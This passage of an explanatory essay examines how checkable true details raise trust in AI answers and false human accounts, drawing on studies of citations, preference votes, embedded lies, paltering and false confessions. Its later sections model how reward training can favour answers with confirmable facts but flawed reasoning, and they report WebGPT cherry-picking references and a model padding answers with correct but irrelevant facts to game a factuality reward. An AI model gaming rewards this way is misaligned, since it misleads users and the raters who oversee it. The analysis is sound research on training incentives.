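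Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a preregistered experiment with a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. The experiment used summaries from Google's AI Overviews on nine questions, such as how often adults need vaccines. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each summary was. Reference links raised trust, and the increase was no smaller when the links were broken or invented. The links had a larger effect on people with less education.

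Links might raise trust in the same way as the photographs in the truthiness experiments, or readers might reason that a writer who cites sources expects someone to check them. But not every reliability cue raises trust. Li and Aral also coloured parts of some summaries to show how confident the AI system was, and this lowered trust even when the colours indicated high confidence.

How unopened sources affect trust matters because users open few of the sources they see. According to *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), users clicked on a cited source in 1% of their visits to pages with an AI Overview. They clicked on search results in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an Overview. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) describes a user study of several chatbots. ChatGPT's references got the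 most attention, but participants moved the mouse over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%.

People describe themselves as more careful than this. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verified a language model's output, and another 51% said they did so selectively. The gap doesn't prove that they exaggerated, because these were different people doing different tasks, and many searches don't need a check. Experts also skip checks. Of the 30 peer reviewers who answered a survey for *GhostCite* (2026), 23 said they did not thoroughly check references, and 24 had never suspected a fake one in a paper they reviewed.

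### Doubt and checking

Participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment gave lower trust ratings to the answers whose citations they inspected. The paper describes this as a decrease in trust "when participants checked the citations", but checking may not have caused the decrease. Participants chose what to inspect, and they may have inspected an answer because they already doubted it. The researchers expected people to check more when they trusted less. They started from the philosopher Annette Baier's account, in which trusting someone partly means not monitoring them, and their regression used trust to predict checking.

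Other explanations are possible. Someone who found an unrelated address had good reason to lower her rating, so some checks probably reduced trust. A habitually sceptical person might also check more citations and give lower ratings without one causing the other. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have had to randomly assign who checked citations.

They would also have needed a better measure of whether participants checked the claims. Moving the mouse over a citation number showed the source's web address, which can reveal that a source is irrelevant but not that it supports the claim. A participant who saw a regulator's address beside the approval year would know that the link looked suitable, but would not have verified the year.

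Li and Aral found that people with more trust in AI search results clicked links more often but spent less time evaluating the results. People may open a link out of interest in the subject, so clicks are an unreliable sign of doubt.

Ding and colleagues also tested whether one check affected trust in later answers. They compared participants' ratings of the three answers before an inspected one with their ratings of the three after it. An unrelated citation should have made participants more suspicious of the chatbot, but their ratings did not change significantly. This is some evidence that the effect of a check does not carry over from one answer to the next, but it rests on few inspections, and the comparison did not cover carry-over between claims in the same answer.

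Interviews offer some hints that people generalise from checks. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people fact-checked data-driven articles with both AI and manual tools. Twelve trusted the AI more when its verdicts agreed with their own checks and less when they did not. However, this was trust in a checking tool, not in the rest of an article. A peer reviewer in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) said that finding a mistaken citation would change their perception of the paper. Neither study measured how large such changes are or whether they are justified.

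### Votes by general users

Comparisons between answers are closer to what raters do, and developers can train on them. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes on a public website where people asked a question, saw answers from two unnamed AI systems with web search, and picked the better one. The researchers then estimated how features of the answers related to winning, using the same kind of formula that Nakano and colleagues used for their reward model.

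Answers with more citations tended to win. To test whether citation quality mattered, the researchers had a language model compare each cited page with the claim it was meant to support in about 800 conversations. A one-unit advantage in supporting citations, on the researchers' scale, would give an otherwise evenly matched answer a 57.1% chance of winning (coefficient 0.285). The same advantage in irrelevant citations would give it a 56.8% chance (coefficient 0.273). Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant relationship with votes.

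Miroyan and colleagues call their analysis purely correlational, so it doesn't show that voters can't tell a good citation from a bad one, or don't try. Irrelevant citations may accompany other things that voters like. For example, longer answers also tended to win, and they have more room for citations of every kind.

The language model may also have labelled some supporting citations as irrelevant and some irrelevant ones as supporting, which would make the two coefficients look more alike than they should. The "irrelevant" label covered pages on related subjects and claims that departed slightly from the source, and a voter might reasonably find such a page useful.

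The votes recorded which answer each user preferred, not which one was correct. Three experts judged 100 of the comparisons and, excluding ties, agreed with the users 68% of the time. Guessing would have given 50% agreement.

### Votes by researchers

Researchers seem to respond differently. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SciArena*, collected 20,832 votes on answers to questions about scientific literature. They recruited 102 researchers who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers, and gave them an hour of training. Again, a language model labelled the citations. The coefficients from the two projects were:

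| Feature of the answer | General users | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.285 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.273 | −0.154 (includes contradicting ones) |
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

If two answers were otherwise evenly matched, a one-unit advantage in supporting citations would raise an answer's chance of winning a researcher's vote to about 54%, while one more unit of bad citations would lower it to about 46%.

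Expertise is a plausible reason for the difference, since someone who knows a field may recognise a misplaced reference without opening it. But the two projects differed in other ways. Zhao and colleagues removed formatting and gave both systems the same retrieved passages. They also put irrelevant and contradicting citations into one category, so the negative coefficient could come mostly from contradictions. And people who ask about scientific literature want the references themselves, whereas a general user may only want an answer. To isolate the effect of expertise, both groups would have to judge the same pairs of answers.

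Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, looked more closely at what the researchers preferred. They reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons, so their main result is not independent evidence. They also analysed 169 comparisons from another dataset, ResearchQA, whose judges came from a pool of 31 PhD-level annotators.

Their analysis separated the number of citations from their diversity, which they measured as entropy:

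diversity = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of an answer's citations that go to a particular source. If two answers each contain four citations, the one that cites four different papers has a diversity of 2, while the one that cites the same paper four times has a diversity of 0.

In the SciArena data, an increase of one standard deviation in the diversity of sources was associated with a 1.8-point higher chance of winning, while the same increase in the number of citations was associated with a 3.5-point lower chance. In the ResearchQA data, the chance was 11.7 points higher with more diversity and 6.5 points lower with more citations. Zhao and colleagues found a slightly positive coefficient for the number of citations in much the same votes. Both results can hold because Hou and colleagues compared answers with similar diversity, length and content. If two answers have equally diverse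 sources, the one with more citations is probably repeating some of them.

ResearchQA's judges also penalised answers in which a citation number had no entry in the reference list, or an entry was never cited in the text. These mismatches were associated with a 10.1-point lower chance of winning. A judge can spot them without opening a source, so the penalty doesn't show that experts checked whether the sources supported the claims. The experts had access to the cited sources, but the *GhostCite* survey gives reason to doubt that they always opened them. Hou and colleagues stress that their estimates are correlations.

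### AI judges

Developers could try to avoid the problem by having a language model judge the answers. Zhao and colleagues tested this on 2,000 of their comparisons. The best model, OpenAI's o3, chose the same answer as the researcher 65.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On a separate sample, two researchers from similar fields agreed 82% of the time. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may agree with researchers more often.

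Hou and colleagues tested four openly available models, Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Skywork, none of which could open the cited sources. In the SciArena data, all four favoured diverse citations more strongly than the human researchers had. An increase of one standard deviation in diversity was associated with a 5.2- to 7.5-point higher chance of winning, depending on the model, compared with 1.8 points for the researchers. The models' preferences differed on the number of citations. For Skywork, which its developers had trained specifically to judge answers, more citations were associated with a 12.8-point lower chance of winning, while Gemma and Qwen showed no significant preference. In ResearchQA, none of the models penalised mismatched citations as strongly as people had.

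In a further experiment, Hou and colleagues damaged the reference list of one randomly chosen answer in each ResearchQA pair and left its text alone. Because they controlled the change, the experiment can show what caused the models' preferences to shift. Giving papers the wrong year or scrambling their titles lowered all four models' preference for the answer by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Wrong years in the past lowered it more than years in the future, even though a future date is obviously impossible.

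Swapping the web addresses so that titles no longer matched their links lowered preference by only 2 to 4 points, and the change was significant for just two models. The models did react to faulty references, but only weakly to mismatched links, which make the sources hardest to check because they lead readers to the wrong pages.

### Explanations and sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether sources help people avoid wrong answers. In a preregistered experiment, 308 participants answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it included an explanation, and whether it included clickable sources. Explanations were supporting details, such as the facts behind an answer or the steps of a calculation.

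Explanations made participants rely more on Theta's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. Sources also increased reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. In the screening answer, the three percentages would be part of the explanation, and the 90% chance of illness would be the answer. The experiment suggests that the percentages would make the wrong conclusion more persuasive before a rater looked any of them up. It can't show whether the facts or the reasoning persuaded people, because Theta's explanations could contain both.

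Kim and colleagues set questions with a correct answer that a source might reveal, while Li and Aral asked for impressions of a text. This difference may explain why the benefit of sources seems to conflict with Li and Aral's finding that even invented links raised trust. Kim and colleagues' participants also felt more confident in their own answers when Theta gave sources. One explanation for both results is that unopened sources reassure people, while people who open them sometimes discover a mistake.

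That explanation is still a conjecture, because Kim and colleagues randomised whether sources were available, not whether participants opened them. Comparing responses to answers with and without sources can't isolate the effect of checking them, since a source may change a reader's trust even if she never opens it.

The benefit also depends on what the sources cover. One question in a preliminary study asked whether Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, which a list of host cities can answer. But even a rater who opened links for all four facts in the screening answer would not find its mistake that way.

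Explanations did not always increase reliance on wrong answers. In Kim and colleagues' study, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictory statements. Participants relied less on those answers than on wrong answers with consistent explanations or none. Because there were only three such explanations, other differences between the questions could have contributed to this result. The screening answer's percentages also contradict its conclusion, but readers have to do the calculation to notice.

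### No direct test so far

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to confirm some claims in an AI answer and then measured their belief in the others. One could exist under different terms in the psychology of testimony or persuasion, possibly using text written by a person.

In their review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. They also separate attempted checks from successful ones. Only six of the 18 studies in their table examined checking. The researchers in those studies varied such things as warnings, explanations, sources and expressions of uncertainty, but none assigned people to confirm part of an answer. The review is mainly about AI systems that organisations offer to customers, patients and employees, so it doesn't cover all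 the relevant research.

Other experiments come close to testing this effect, but each lacks a necessary part. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants chose whether to open links or search the web, as in Yazan and colleagues' study. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) varied how detailed and confident an AI system's response was and measured beliefs before and after, but did not assign anyone to confirm the details. Do and Geyer's study of highlighted text measured trust in the whole system instead of belief in the unmarked parts.

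A direct test would need large groups. Suppose half of all readers accept a conclusion when nothing has been confirmed, and confirming the surrounding facts raises this to 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 1,560 people in each of two groups. If the true increase were 10 points, about 390 per group would be enough. Li and Aral's sample shows that groups of this size are feasible.

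Assigning the checks would also change who does them. People who choose to check often do so because they are suspicious, and a successful lookup may reassure them more than it reassures someone who was told to check. The result would therefore apply more directly to raters who are required to look up facts than to users who check because something seems wrong.

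## True details inside false accounts

A liar with only one thing to hide can tell the truth about everything else, and a listener who checks only those other details will find nothing wrong. *Verbal Indicators of Omission Lies*, a guide from Britain's Centre for Research and Evidence on Security Threats (CREST), gives the example of a suspect who doesn't want to admit that he had lunch in a particular restaurant. When the police ask about his day, he could invent all of it, which would be an outright lie. He could leave out the restaurant, which would be an omission lie. Or he could describe the day truthfully and invent only what he did at lunchtime, which would be an embedded lie.

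Embedded lies have practical advantages. The suspect remembers his real morning, so he doesn't have to make it up or rehearse it. If the police interview him again a month later, he will probably describe the same morning, whereas he might contradict himself about an invented one. If they call his office, his colleagues will confirm that he was there until noon. He only has to stay consistent about lunch, and only a check on lunch could expose him.

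### How liars build their accounts

In many experiments on lying, researchers tell participants to make something up. Leins, Fisher and Ross (2013), in *Exploring Liars' Strategies for Creating Deceptive Reports*, let liars choose their own content. In two studies, the first with only 35 participants, 67% and 86% of liars described an event they had really experienced and presented it as what they had been doing at the time in question. Most of the details were also real, and came from recent, frequent and routine events. For example, someone who goes to the gym every Tuesday can describe last week's visit as if it were yesterday's, with the right equipment, route and receptionist's name but the wrong day.

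For *Lie prevalence, lie characteristics and strategies of self-reported good liars* (2019), Verigin, Meijer and colleagues surveyed 194 people online. Participants rated how good they were at getting away with lies, from 1 to 10, and picked their strategies from a list. The researchers classed the 68 who rated themselves 8 or higher as good liars and the 51 who rated themselves 3 or lower as poor ones.

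| Strategy | Poor liars | Good liars |
|---|---|---|
| Embed the lie in an otherwise true story | 26% | 65% |
| Give details that nobody can check | 24% | 52% |
| Match the type of detail in the lie to the true parts | 24% | 47% |
| Avoid details or stay vague | 55% | 31% |
| Make everything up | 4% | 9% |

The survey didn't test whether these people lied well, so the "good liars" may just have been confident ones. The list may also have influenced the answers. When participants first described their strategies in their own words, 28% of the good liars and 14% of the poor ones mentioned staying close to the truth, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

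Loconte and Kleinberg (2025), in *When lies are mostly truthful*, collected a much larger set of examples. They asked 1,042 people to write a true account of a personal experience and a false version that would gain them some advantage, then to mark the lies in the false version. One participant had been driving home with their mother and a dog when another car ignored a stop sign and hit them. The researchers asked for a version that would increase the insurance payment. The participant kept the journey, the passengers, the stop sign and the collision, and added that the mother's leg was badly hurt. Confirming the collision would have shown an insurer only that an injury was possible.

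On average, lies accounted for 32% of the words in the false versions. We can't infer from this how much of an ordinary lie is true, because Loconte and Kleinberg told participants to alter a real event rather than invent one. But even the false parts of an account can contain real memories. Participants said that 36% of their lies drew directly on their own past experiences, slightly more than the 34% they had imagined.

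False accounts that contain true details are hard to tell from true ones. Loconte and Kleinberg trained several language models to tell them apart, and the best classified 64% of the texts correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Another model, which had reached 79% on earlier collections of true and false statements, reached 56% on these. The texts that the best model classified correctly contained slightly more lies on average than the ones it got wrong (5.3 against 4.4), which fits the idea that a false account is easier to recognise when less of it is true.

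Looking for a change in quality between the true and false parts of a statement may not help people judge it much more accurately. Verigin (2019), in *The Effect of Embedded Lies on the Verbal Quality of Statements*, asked 148 people to judge statements, and those told to compare one part of a statement with another were no more accurate. This may be because liars adjust the true parts too. In another of her experiments, 144 people gave statements in two parts, and they gave less detail in the first part if the second was going to be a lie, perhaps to keep the two consistent.

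A listener who can't tell a lie from the truth by listening has to rely on checking, and an account with an embedded lie still contains plenty of true statements to check. But these studies are only indirect evidence that verified details inflate trust, because none of them had listeners confirm the true parts and then say how far they believed the rest.

### Details an investigator could check

The verifiability approach, a method of lie detection, is based on the observation that liars avoid details an investigator could check, which seems to contradict all this. *Digging Further Into the Speech of Liars* (Nahari and Nisin, 2019) explains this as the result of a dilemma. Liars want to give many details because detailed accounts sound honest, but every false detail is a risk if someone investigates it. They can avoid this risk by giving details that nobody can check. *Applying the Verifiability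 Approach to Deception Detection in Alibi Witness Situations* (Vernham, Vrij and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a suspect who says he saw some joggers in the park. A truthful person might instead say that he entered the park at 9:15 and ran into his friend George from rugby.

The verifiability approach counts a detail as verifiable if someone could check it, either because the speaker did the activity with an identifiable person, because an identifiable person witnessed it, or because it left a record, such as a card payment or camera footage. *The verifiability approach to deception detection* (Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a student who wrote that the person at a cafeteria counter had told him his sandwich would take five minutes. This detail counts because an investigator could use the time and place to find that person. Such details are checkable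 but remain unverified, since nobody looks for the person at the counter.

In the first study, *Exploiting Liars' Verbal Strategies by Examining the Verifiability of Details* (Nahari, Vrij and Fisher, 2014), 38 people wrote truthfully or falsely about what they had been doing during a recent half-hour. The liars gave fewer checkable details than the truth tellers and about as many uncheckable ones. Counting only checkable details classified 79% of the participants correctly (30 people), compared with 63% (24 people) when all details were counted. The sample was small, so the difference amounts to six people.

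*The verifiability approach* (Nahari, Vrij and Fisher, 2014), by the same researchers, then tested what happens when people know about the method. In the study, 44 people committed a mock crime and lied about it, while 43 others told the truth about innocent activities. The researchers warned half of the participants that someone would check whether their details were verifiable. The warning led truth tellers to give more checkable details but had no such effect on liars, who presumably had none to add. Among those warned, truth tellers gave an average of 17.9 checkable details and liars 7.0, a difference of 1.14 standard deviations, which is very large for a single sign of lying.

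An earlier review found 13 published reports, all involving researchers who had developed the approach. Verschuere and colleagues therefore ran an independent replication in Amsterdam and registered their plan before collecting data. Liars stole and copied an exam, while truth tellers went about their usual business on campus for 15 minutes. All 72 participants received the warning and then wrote a statement to convince an interviewer of their innocence. Truth tellers gave 7.2 checkable details on average and liars 3.8, so the effect was in the expected direction but less than half as large as before (d = 0.50, 95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.98). At that size, a randomly chosen truth teller would give more checkable details than a randomly chosen liar about 64% of the time. In *The Verifiability Approach*, Palena, Caso and colleagues combined 20 results from 1,532 people and found a similar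 effect (0.42).

It isn't clear that liars avoid checkable details in particular. In the replication, they gave fewer details altogether, and the total number of details separated liars from truth tellers better (d = 0.80) than the number of checkable ones did. The same was true of the original data (1.56 against 1.14). Liars also gave fewer uncheckable details, an average of 13.8 compared with 17.6 for truth tellers. They may say less overall, perhaps because, as *Verbal Lie Detection* suggests, anything they say might give investigators a lead.

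The replication may also have been a weak test of whether liars fear being checked. Only 33 of the 72 participants thought the interviewer was likely to check their details. The others had some reason for doubt, since a university researcher can't easily obtain camera footage or question strangers.

### Which details liars avoid

Both sets of findings make sense if liars avoid checkable details about the disputed act but supply them freely about everything else. Suppose a man drops his laptop in March, insures it in April and claims that he dropped it in May. He can provide a genuine receipt, serial number and technician's report, and name a friend who saw it fall. He will be vague only about the date, and an insurer who phones the friend may hear a convincing description of the accident and not think to ask when it happened.

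This explanation also fits the survey of self-rated good liars. Of the 68, 44 embedded their lies in true stories and 35 gave details that nobody could check, so at least 11 did both. Verigin and colleagues did not ask whether people combined the two strategies in a single lie, but a speaker can easily do so by giving true, checkable details about the circumstances around the lie and uncheckable details about the lie itself.

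False alibis also combine true details with lies. Vernham and colleagues sent some pairs of friends to a nearby park to answer questions such as how many slides the playground had. In other pairs, one friend did this alone while the other stole £20 from an office, and both then had to claim that they had been in the park together. The friend who went to the park could describe it accurately and lied only about having company.

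Counting every checkable detail in that friend's statement would be misleading, because many would be true but show only that one person had been in the park. Vernham and colleagues therefore separately counted the checkable details that proved the two were together. A claim that they were together counted only if it mentioned something else that could confirm it, such as another person or a security camera. Truth-telling pairs gave more of these details than lying pairs. The researchers predicted no difference in the other checkable details, because at least one member of every pair had been to the park.

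A suspect might say that he met George from rugby in the park that morning. An investigator can confirm that George exists by finding his name on the club's membership list, and George can confirm that he was in the park. But the suspect could have known both facts without being there, so George supports the alibi only if he says they met. In its guide to the verifiability approach, CREST rightly claims only that checking such details helps establish whether "these parts" of a statement are truthful.

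How much true material a liar has depends on what else he was doing. In *Can someone fabricate verifiable details when planning in advance?*, 102 people imagined stealing money, either from a café during opening hours or from a closed bank, and planned an alibi. A thief in the café could also buy a coffee and keep the receipt, which would give him a true and innocent detail from the scene, while a thief in the closed bank would have no innocent activity there to describe.

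Nahari and Nisin expect liars who have to mention something checkable about the disputed act to make it slow to check, for example by mentioning "a friend" without giving a name. They offered this as an idea for future research. If it is right, investigators could learn more from where an account becomes vague than from its total number of details.

### Misleading with true statements alone

An embedded lie contains at least one false statement, so an investigator who checks everything will eventually find it. But people can also deceive without saying anything false. In *Artful Paltering*, Todd Rogers, Richard Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) studied the deliberate use of true statements to create a false impression, which they call paltering. If the insurer asks whether the laptop was working in April, the man could reply that in two years it had never needed a repair shop. That might be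 true up to the day he dropped it, but it implies that the laptop was working in April.

Paltering differs from an omission lie because the speaker actively says something misleading instead of staying silent. In pilot studies and experiments, mainly on negotiation, Rogers and colleagues found that paltering was common and that many negotiators preferred it to making false statements. When judging it, people who paltered emphasised that they had told the truth, while the people they had misled emphasised the false impression. Paltering could win a negotiator a better deal, but it also made the talks more likely to break down and damaged the negotiator's reputation.

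Checking individual claims can't expose paltering, because every claim is true. If the man makes 20 true statements and the insurer verifies all 20, it will still falsely believe that the laptop worked in April, because it inferred that itself. This can also happen when nobody means to mislead. Suppose the chatbot in the screening example had listed its four correct facts and stopped. A rater could have verified the entire answer, and a patient who made the same mistake as most of Gigerenzer's gynaecologists would still have concluded that she was very likely ill.

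### Confessions with accurate details

A false account can also contain true details that the speaker never knew. The law professor Brandon Garrett studied people who confessed to serious crimes, mostly rapes and murders, and whom DNA testing later cleared. In *The Substance of False Confessions* (2010), he examined about 40 such cases, and all but two of the confessions included specific, accurate information about the crime. In *Contaminated Confessions Revisited* (2015), he added 26 more recent cases, and again all but two contained details that matched the evidence.

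These people were innocent, so they couldn't have remembered the details. Garrett concluded that police had most likely revealed them during the interrogation, which he calls contamination. An officer can do this unintentionally, by asking a leading question or showing the suspect a photograph of the scene. The suspect then repeats the information, and it goes into the confession as something he knew. A frightened person with no skill at lying can therefore give a false confession that contains true details, and the police who supplied those details later treat them as proof.

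Garrett's cases show that a false confession can contain many correct details, but his counts don't mean that nearly all false confessions are this accurate. He studied people who had been through the courts and whose cases left DNA to test. A confession that got the weapon and the location wrong would have been less likely to lead to a conviction, and so less likely to be included.

A correct detail in a confession is worthless as evidence of guilt if the police supplied it. Suppose a guilty suspect would describe the weapon correctly 90% of the time, and an innocent one who had heard nothing about it would guess correctly 1% of the time. A correct description then has a likelihood ratio of 90, meaning it multiplies the odds of guilt by 90. But if an officer has already mentioned the weapon, an innocent suspect who is confessing might also describe it correctly 90% of the time. The ratio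 would then be 1, and the description would leave the odds of guilt unchanged.

Courts often can't tell whether an officer mentioned it. If *c* is the chance that he did, the ratio is:

0.90 / (0.90*c* + 0.01(1 − *c*))

If the chance *c* that an officer revealed a detail to an innocent suspect is 10%, a correct description of that detail multiplies the odds of guilt by about 9. If *c* is 50%, it only doubles them. When an officer who revealed one detail would have revealed them all, further matches add little, because the total multiplier can't exceed 1/*c*, which is 10 in the first case and 2 in the second. A confession with 30 correct details may seem overwhelming, but its value as evidence still depends on how likely it is that an officer revealed them.

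Investigators can reduce *c* by recording the whole interrogation, so that others can see who mentioned each detail first. They can also look for information that no officer had. If a suspect leads the police to a knife they had not found, the police can't have told him where it was. As with anonymous tips, investigators still have to ask who else could have known.

### Mixtures that nobody intended

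An AI answer can have the structure of an embedded lie even if the system has nothing like an intention to deceive. The true facts and the false conclusion in the screening answer probably came from different sources, as they did in the alibi and the contaminated confession, so confirming the facts doesn't test the conclusion.

Vernham and colleagues' distinction between kinds of checkable detail is therefore useful for rating answers. The approval year is like the accurate description of the park, while the three percentages bear on the point at issue. Before trusting an answer more because a fact checked out, a rater could ask whether the conclusion would be less likely if that fact had turned out differently.

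Contamination can also occur in chatbot answers, because users often put facts into their questions, for example by pasting in a test result or a paragraph from a leaflet. If the chatbot repeats a figure from the question and the rater confirms it, she learns nothing about whether the chatbot gets facts right without help. But unlike a court that has no recording of the interrogation, she can usually read the question and see which details the chatbot got from it.

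A confused chatbot differs from a liar in which true details it includes. A liar who wanted to frighten the patient would have left out the fact that only 1% of people have the disease, since anyone who knows some statistics can use it to refute the 90% figure. The chatbot included that fact alongside its mistake. Because an honestly confused answer can contain the evidence of its own error, raters who know how to use that evidence are more likely to catch the error than they would be with a competent liar.

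Chatbots also make up details that a cautious liar would avoid. A liar who expected to be checked would be unlikely to cite a scientific paper that doesn't exist, because a short search could expose him, but language models sometimes do this. The verifiability approach would therefore be a poor guide to AI answers, because it relies on a speaker who knows which parts are false and worries about being checked. Even with human liars, the effect is modest. A rater can't tell whether a chatbot found or invented the names, dates and page numbers in an answer by counting them.

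In another respect, a liar is easier to investigate than a chatbot. Detectives know that a suspect has a reason to lie about where he was at the time of the theft, so they can concentrate on that hour. A rater can't use a motive to locate a chatbot's errors, so the best she can do is ask which part of the answer would have been hardest to get right. In the screening example, that is the step from the percentages to the patient's chance of being ill.

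Liars also adapt to the people who question them. If insurers started asking every witness for the month of an accident, dishonest claimants would prepare for the question. Training a chatbot on many raters' verdicts could similarly favour answers whose checkable facts are right but whose reasoning is wrong, even if nobody intends it. Unlike a liar, the chatbot doesn't revise its answer in anticipation of a particular rater checking the dates.

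## What a model learns from partly checked ratings

One rater's inflated trust in one answer has little effect on a model. The effect is larger if many raters make the same mistake, because the reward model learns to give higher scores to whatever they consistently prefer.

### From belief to score

Suppose raters compare two answers to the same question. Answer A contains six checkable facts and flawed reasoning, while answer B contains two checkable facts and sound reasoning. All eight facts are correct, and a rater looks up every one. She can't assess the reasoning, so she starts with a 50% belief that each answer's reasoning is sound and adds 6 percentage points for each fact she confirms:

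A: 50% + 6 × 6% = 86%

B: 50% + 2 × 6% = 62%

Suppose also that she tends to prefer the answer whose reasoning she believes more, and that her choices follow a logistic curve with a slope of 5:

P(prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−5 × (0.86 − 0.62))) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.2)) ≈ 77%

Trained on this 77% preference, a reward model like the one in WebGPT scores A 1.2 points higher. If many pairs of answers follow the same pattern, the model learns to add 0.3 points for each additional confirmable fact and nothing for sound reasoning, because reasoning never affected a verdict.

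Training can make this preference more extreme. Developers can generate several answers to a question and keep only the one with the highest score, as Nakano and colleagues did with 4, 16 or 64 answers. Suppose a chatbot is equally likely to write an answer like A or one like B. If it writes four, the highest-scoring one will be like A unless all four are like B, so developers will keep an answer like A 1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 94% of the time. With 16 answers, they would keep one like B less than once in 60,000 questions. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, although developers often limit the change by adding a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

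The share of A's advantage that comes from inflation depends on how strongly the confirmed facts indicate sound reasoning. The good retriever from the earlier calculation gets 98% of details right when its reasoning is sound and 95% when it is flawed, so six confirmed facts justify raising the probability of sound reasoning from 50% to only 55%, and two justify raising it to 52%. A rater with those beliefs would choose A about 54% of the time, so inflation accounts for the other 23 points of A's 77%.

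Removing the inflation might not solve the problem. A reward model that learned the smaller preference accurately would still score A higher, and choosing the best of four answers would still select A's type 94% of the time. In practice, though, the difference would be only about 0.15 points, and errors in the reward model might hide it.

Training can also change how strongly a confirmed fact indicates sound reasoning. Suppose the chatbot's details were originally right 75% of the time when its reasoning was flawed. Six confirmed facts would then justify 83% confidence that the reasoning was sound, and two would justify 63%, so adding 6 points per fact would be about right. But if training raised that 75% to 95%, six confirmed facts would justify only 55% confidence. A rater who still added 6 points per fact would overestimate the chance that A's reasoning was sound by 31 points.

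### What would weaken the result

The example assumes that raters never test the reasoning. A would lose its majority only if at least about 35% of raters tested it and always chose B as a result. If fewer did, a reward model fitted to everyone's verdicts would still score A higher.

Raters who try to test the reasoning will also make mistakes. Suppose they reported an error in A 39% of the time and in B 16% of the time, the rates Park and colleagues found for explanations with a missing step and for intact ones. If they chose the other answer whenever they reported an error in only one, and otherwise followed the original curve, they would still choose A about 54% of the time. Actual rates could be quite different.

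The result would also be weaker if answers with more facts tended to have better reasoning. Suppose that in 80% of pairs with one sound and one flawed answer, the sound one has the six facts. The sound answer would then win 66% of comparisons, and rewarding facts would improve the reasoning too. This benefit might not last if the model can add facts more easily than it can improve its reasoning. It could then raise its score by adding facts to flawed answers, which would make the number of facts a poorer guide to the reasoning.

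Raters also won't necessarily reward every additional fact. Belief can't keep rising by six points per fact after the eighth, when it reaches 98%, and raters may dislike an answer padded with trivia. The researchers whose preferences Hou and colleagues analysed favoured fewer but more diverse citations.

The reward model has to recognise confirmable facts from the text alone. It might instead learn to reward things that often accompany confirmed facts, such as dates and percentages. Raters would mark down answers with false dates, but the reward model could penalise false dates in new answers only if it could distinguish them from true ones.

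### Judging answers by their references

Nakano and colleagues recognised part of this problem when they built WebGPT, an early question-answering system with web search. They had raters judge its answers by their references, partly because raters agree more often when they have a clear procedure for doing so. But the researchers warned in 2021 that this procedure also gave the model an incentive to cherry-pick references that raters would find convincing. OpenAI said when it announced WebGPT that citing sources would eventually not be enough for judging accuracy.

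Nakano and colleagues thought they saw early signs of cherry-picking, because WebGPT usually accepted the assumptions built into a question. They also reported that the false claims it still made up typically came from mistakes in paraphrasing or combining information. This would be expected if raters rewarded facts more than reasoning, but web search could also explain it, because a model that copies from web pages can get individual facts right and still combine them badly, whatever its raters prefer.

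*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar system, DeepMind's GopherCite, which supported each answer with an exact quotation from a web page. Raters judged whether the answer was plausible (a reasonable reply to the question) and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. The best versions met both conditions for 80% of short factual questions and 67% of questions that asked for an explanation.

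The researchers then used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, for example, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported. When they saw the answers without quotations and alongside reference answers, they found only 22.2% truthful and informative. The original Gopher model scored 21.2% on the second measure, so learning to quote evidence barely helped.

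The quotation may not have fooled the raters, whose comments suggested they knew such answers were not literally true. Menick and colleagues had not prepared them for slogans or fiction. The format also made it difficult to give a true answer, because a system that must quote its evidence needs a page saying that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings.

Raters did catch some answers in which a correct fact failed to answer the question. Asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite answered that they are the only fruit that does. The page it quoted contained the same claim, so the raters marked the answer as supported, but they also marked it as implausible. They could record both verdicts because they judged support and plausibility separately.

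A less obvious gap in an explanation would be harder to catch. Menick and colleagues acknowledged that GopherCite gave only one quotation per answer, whereas some claims need several pieces of evidence or an argument for why the claim follows from the evidence.

### Automatic fact-checkers

Newer methods for training models to be factual often replace the rater with software. The software splits an answer into separate claims and typically uses a language model to check each one against search results. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) cut the time one such checker takes from about two minutes per answer to less than five seconds, making it fast enough to score answers during training.

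They found that rewarding only the share of correct claims led to shorter and less detailed answers, because a model can get one fact right more easily than 50. Rewarding the number of correct claims as well would leave another loophole. In an early experiment, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" said that he was an immigration attorney and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. Chen and colleagues therefore used a reward with three parts:

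reward = *F* / (*T* + 1) + *λ* log(1 + *F*) + *μ* × (1 if the answer beats a reference answer, otherwise 0)

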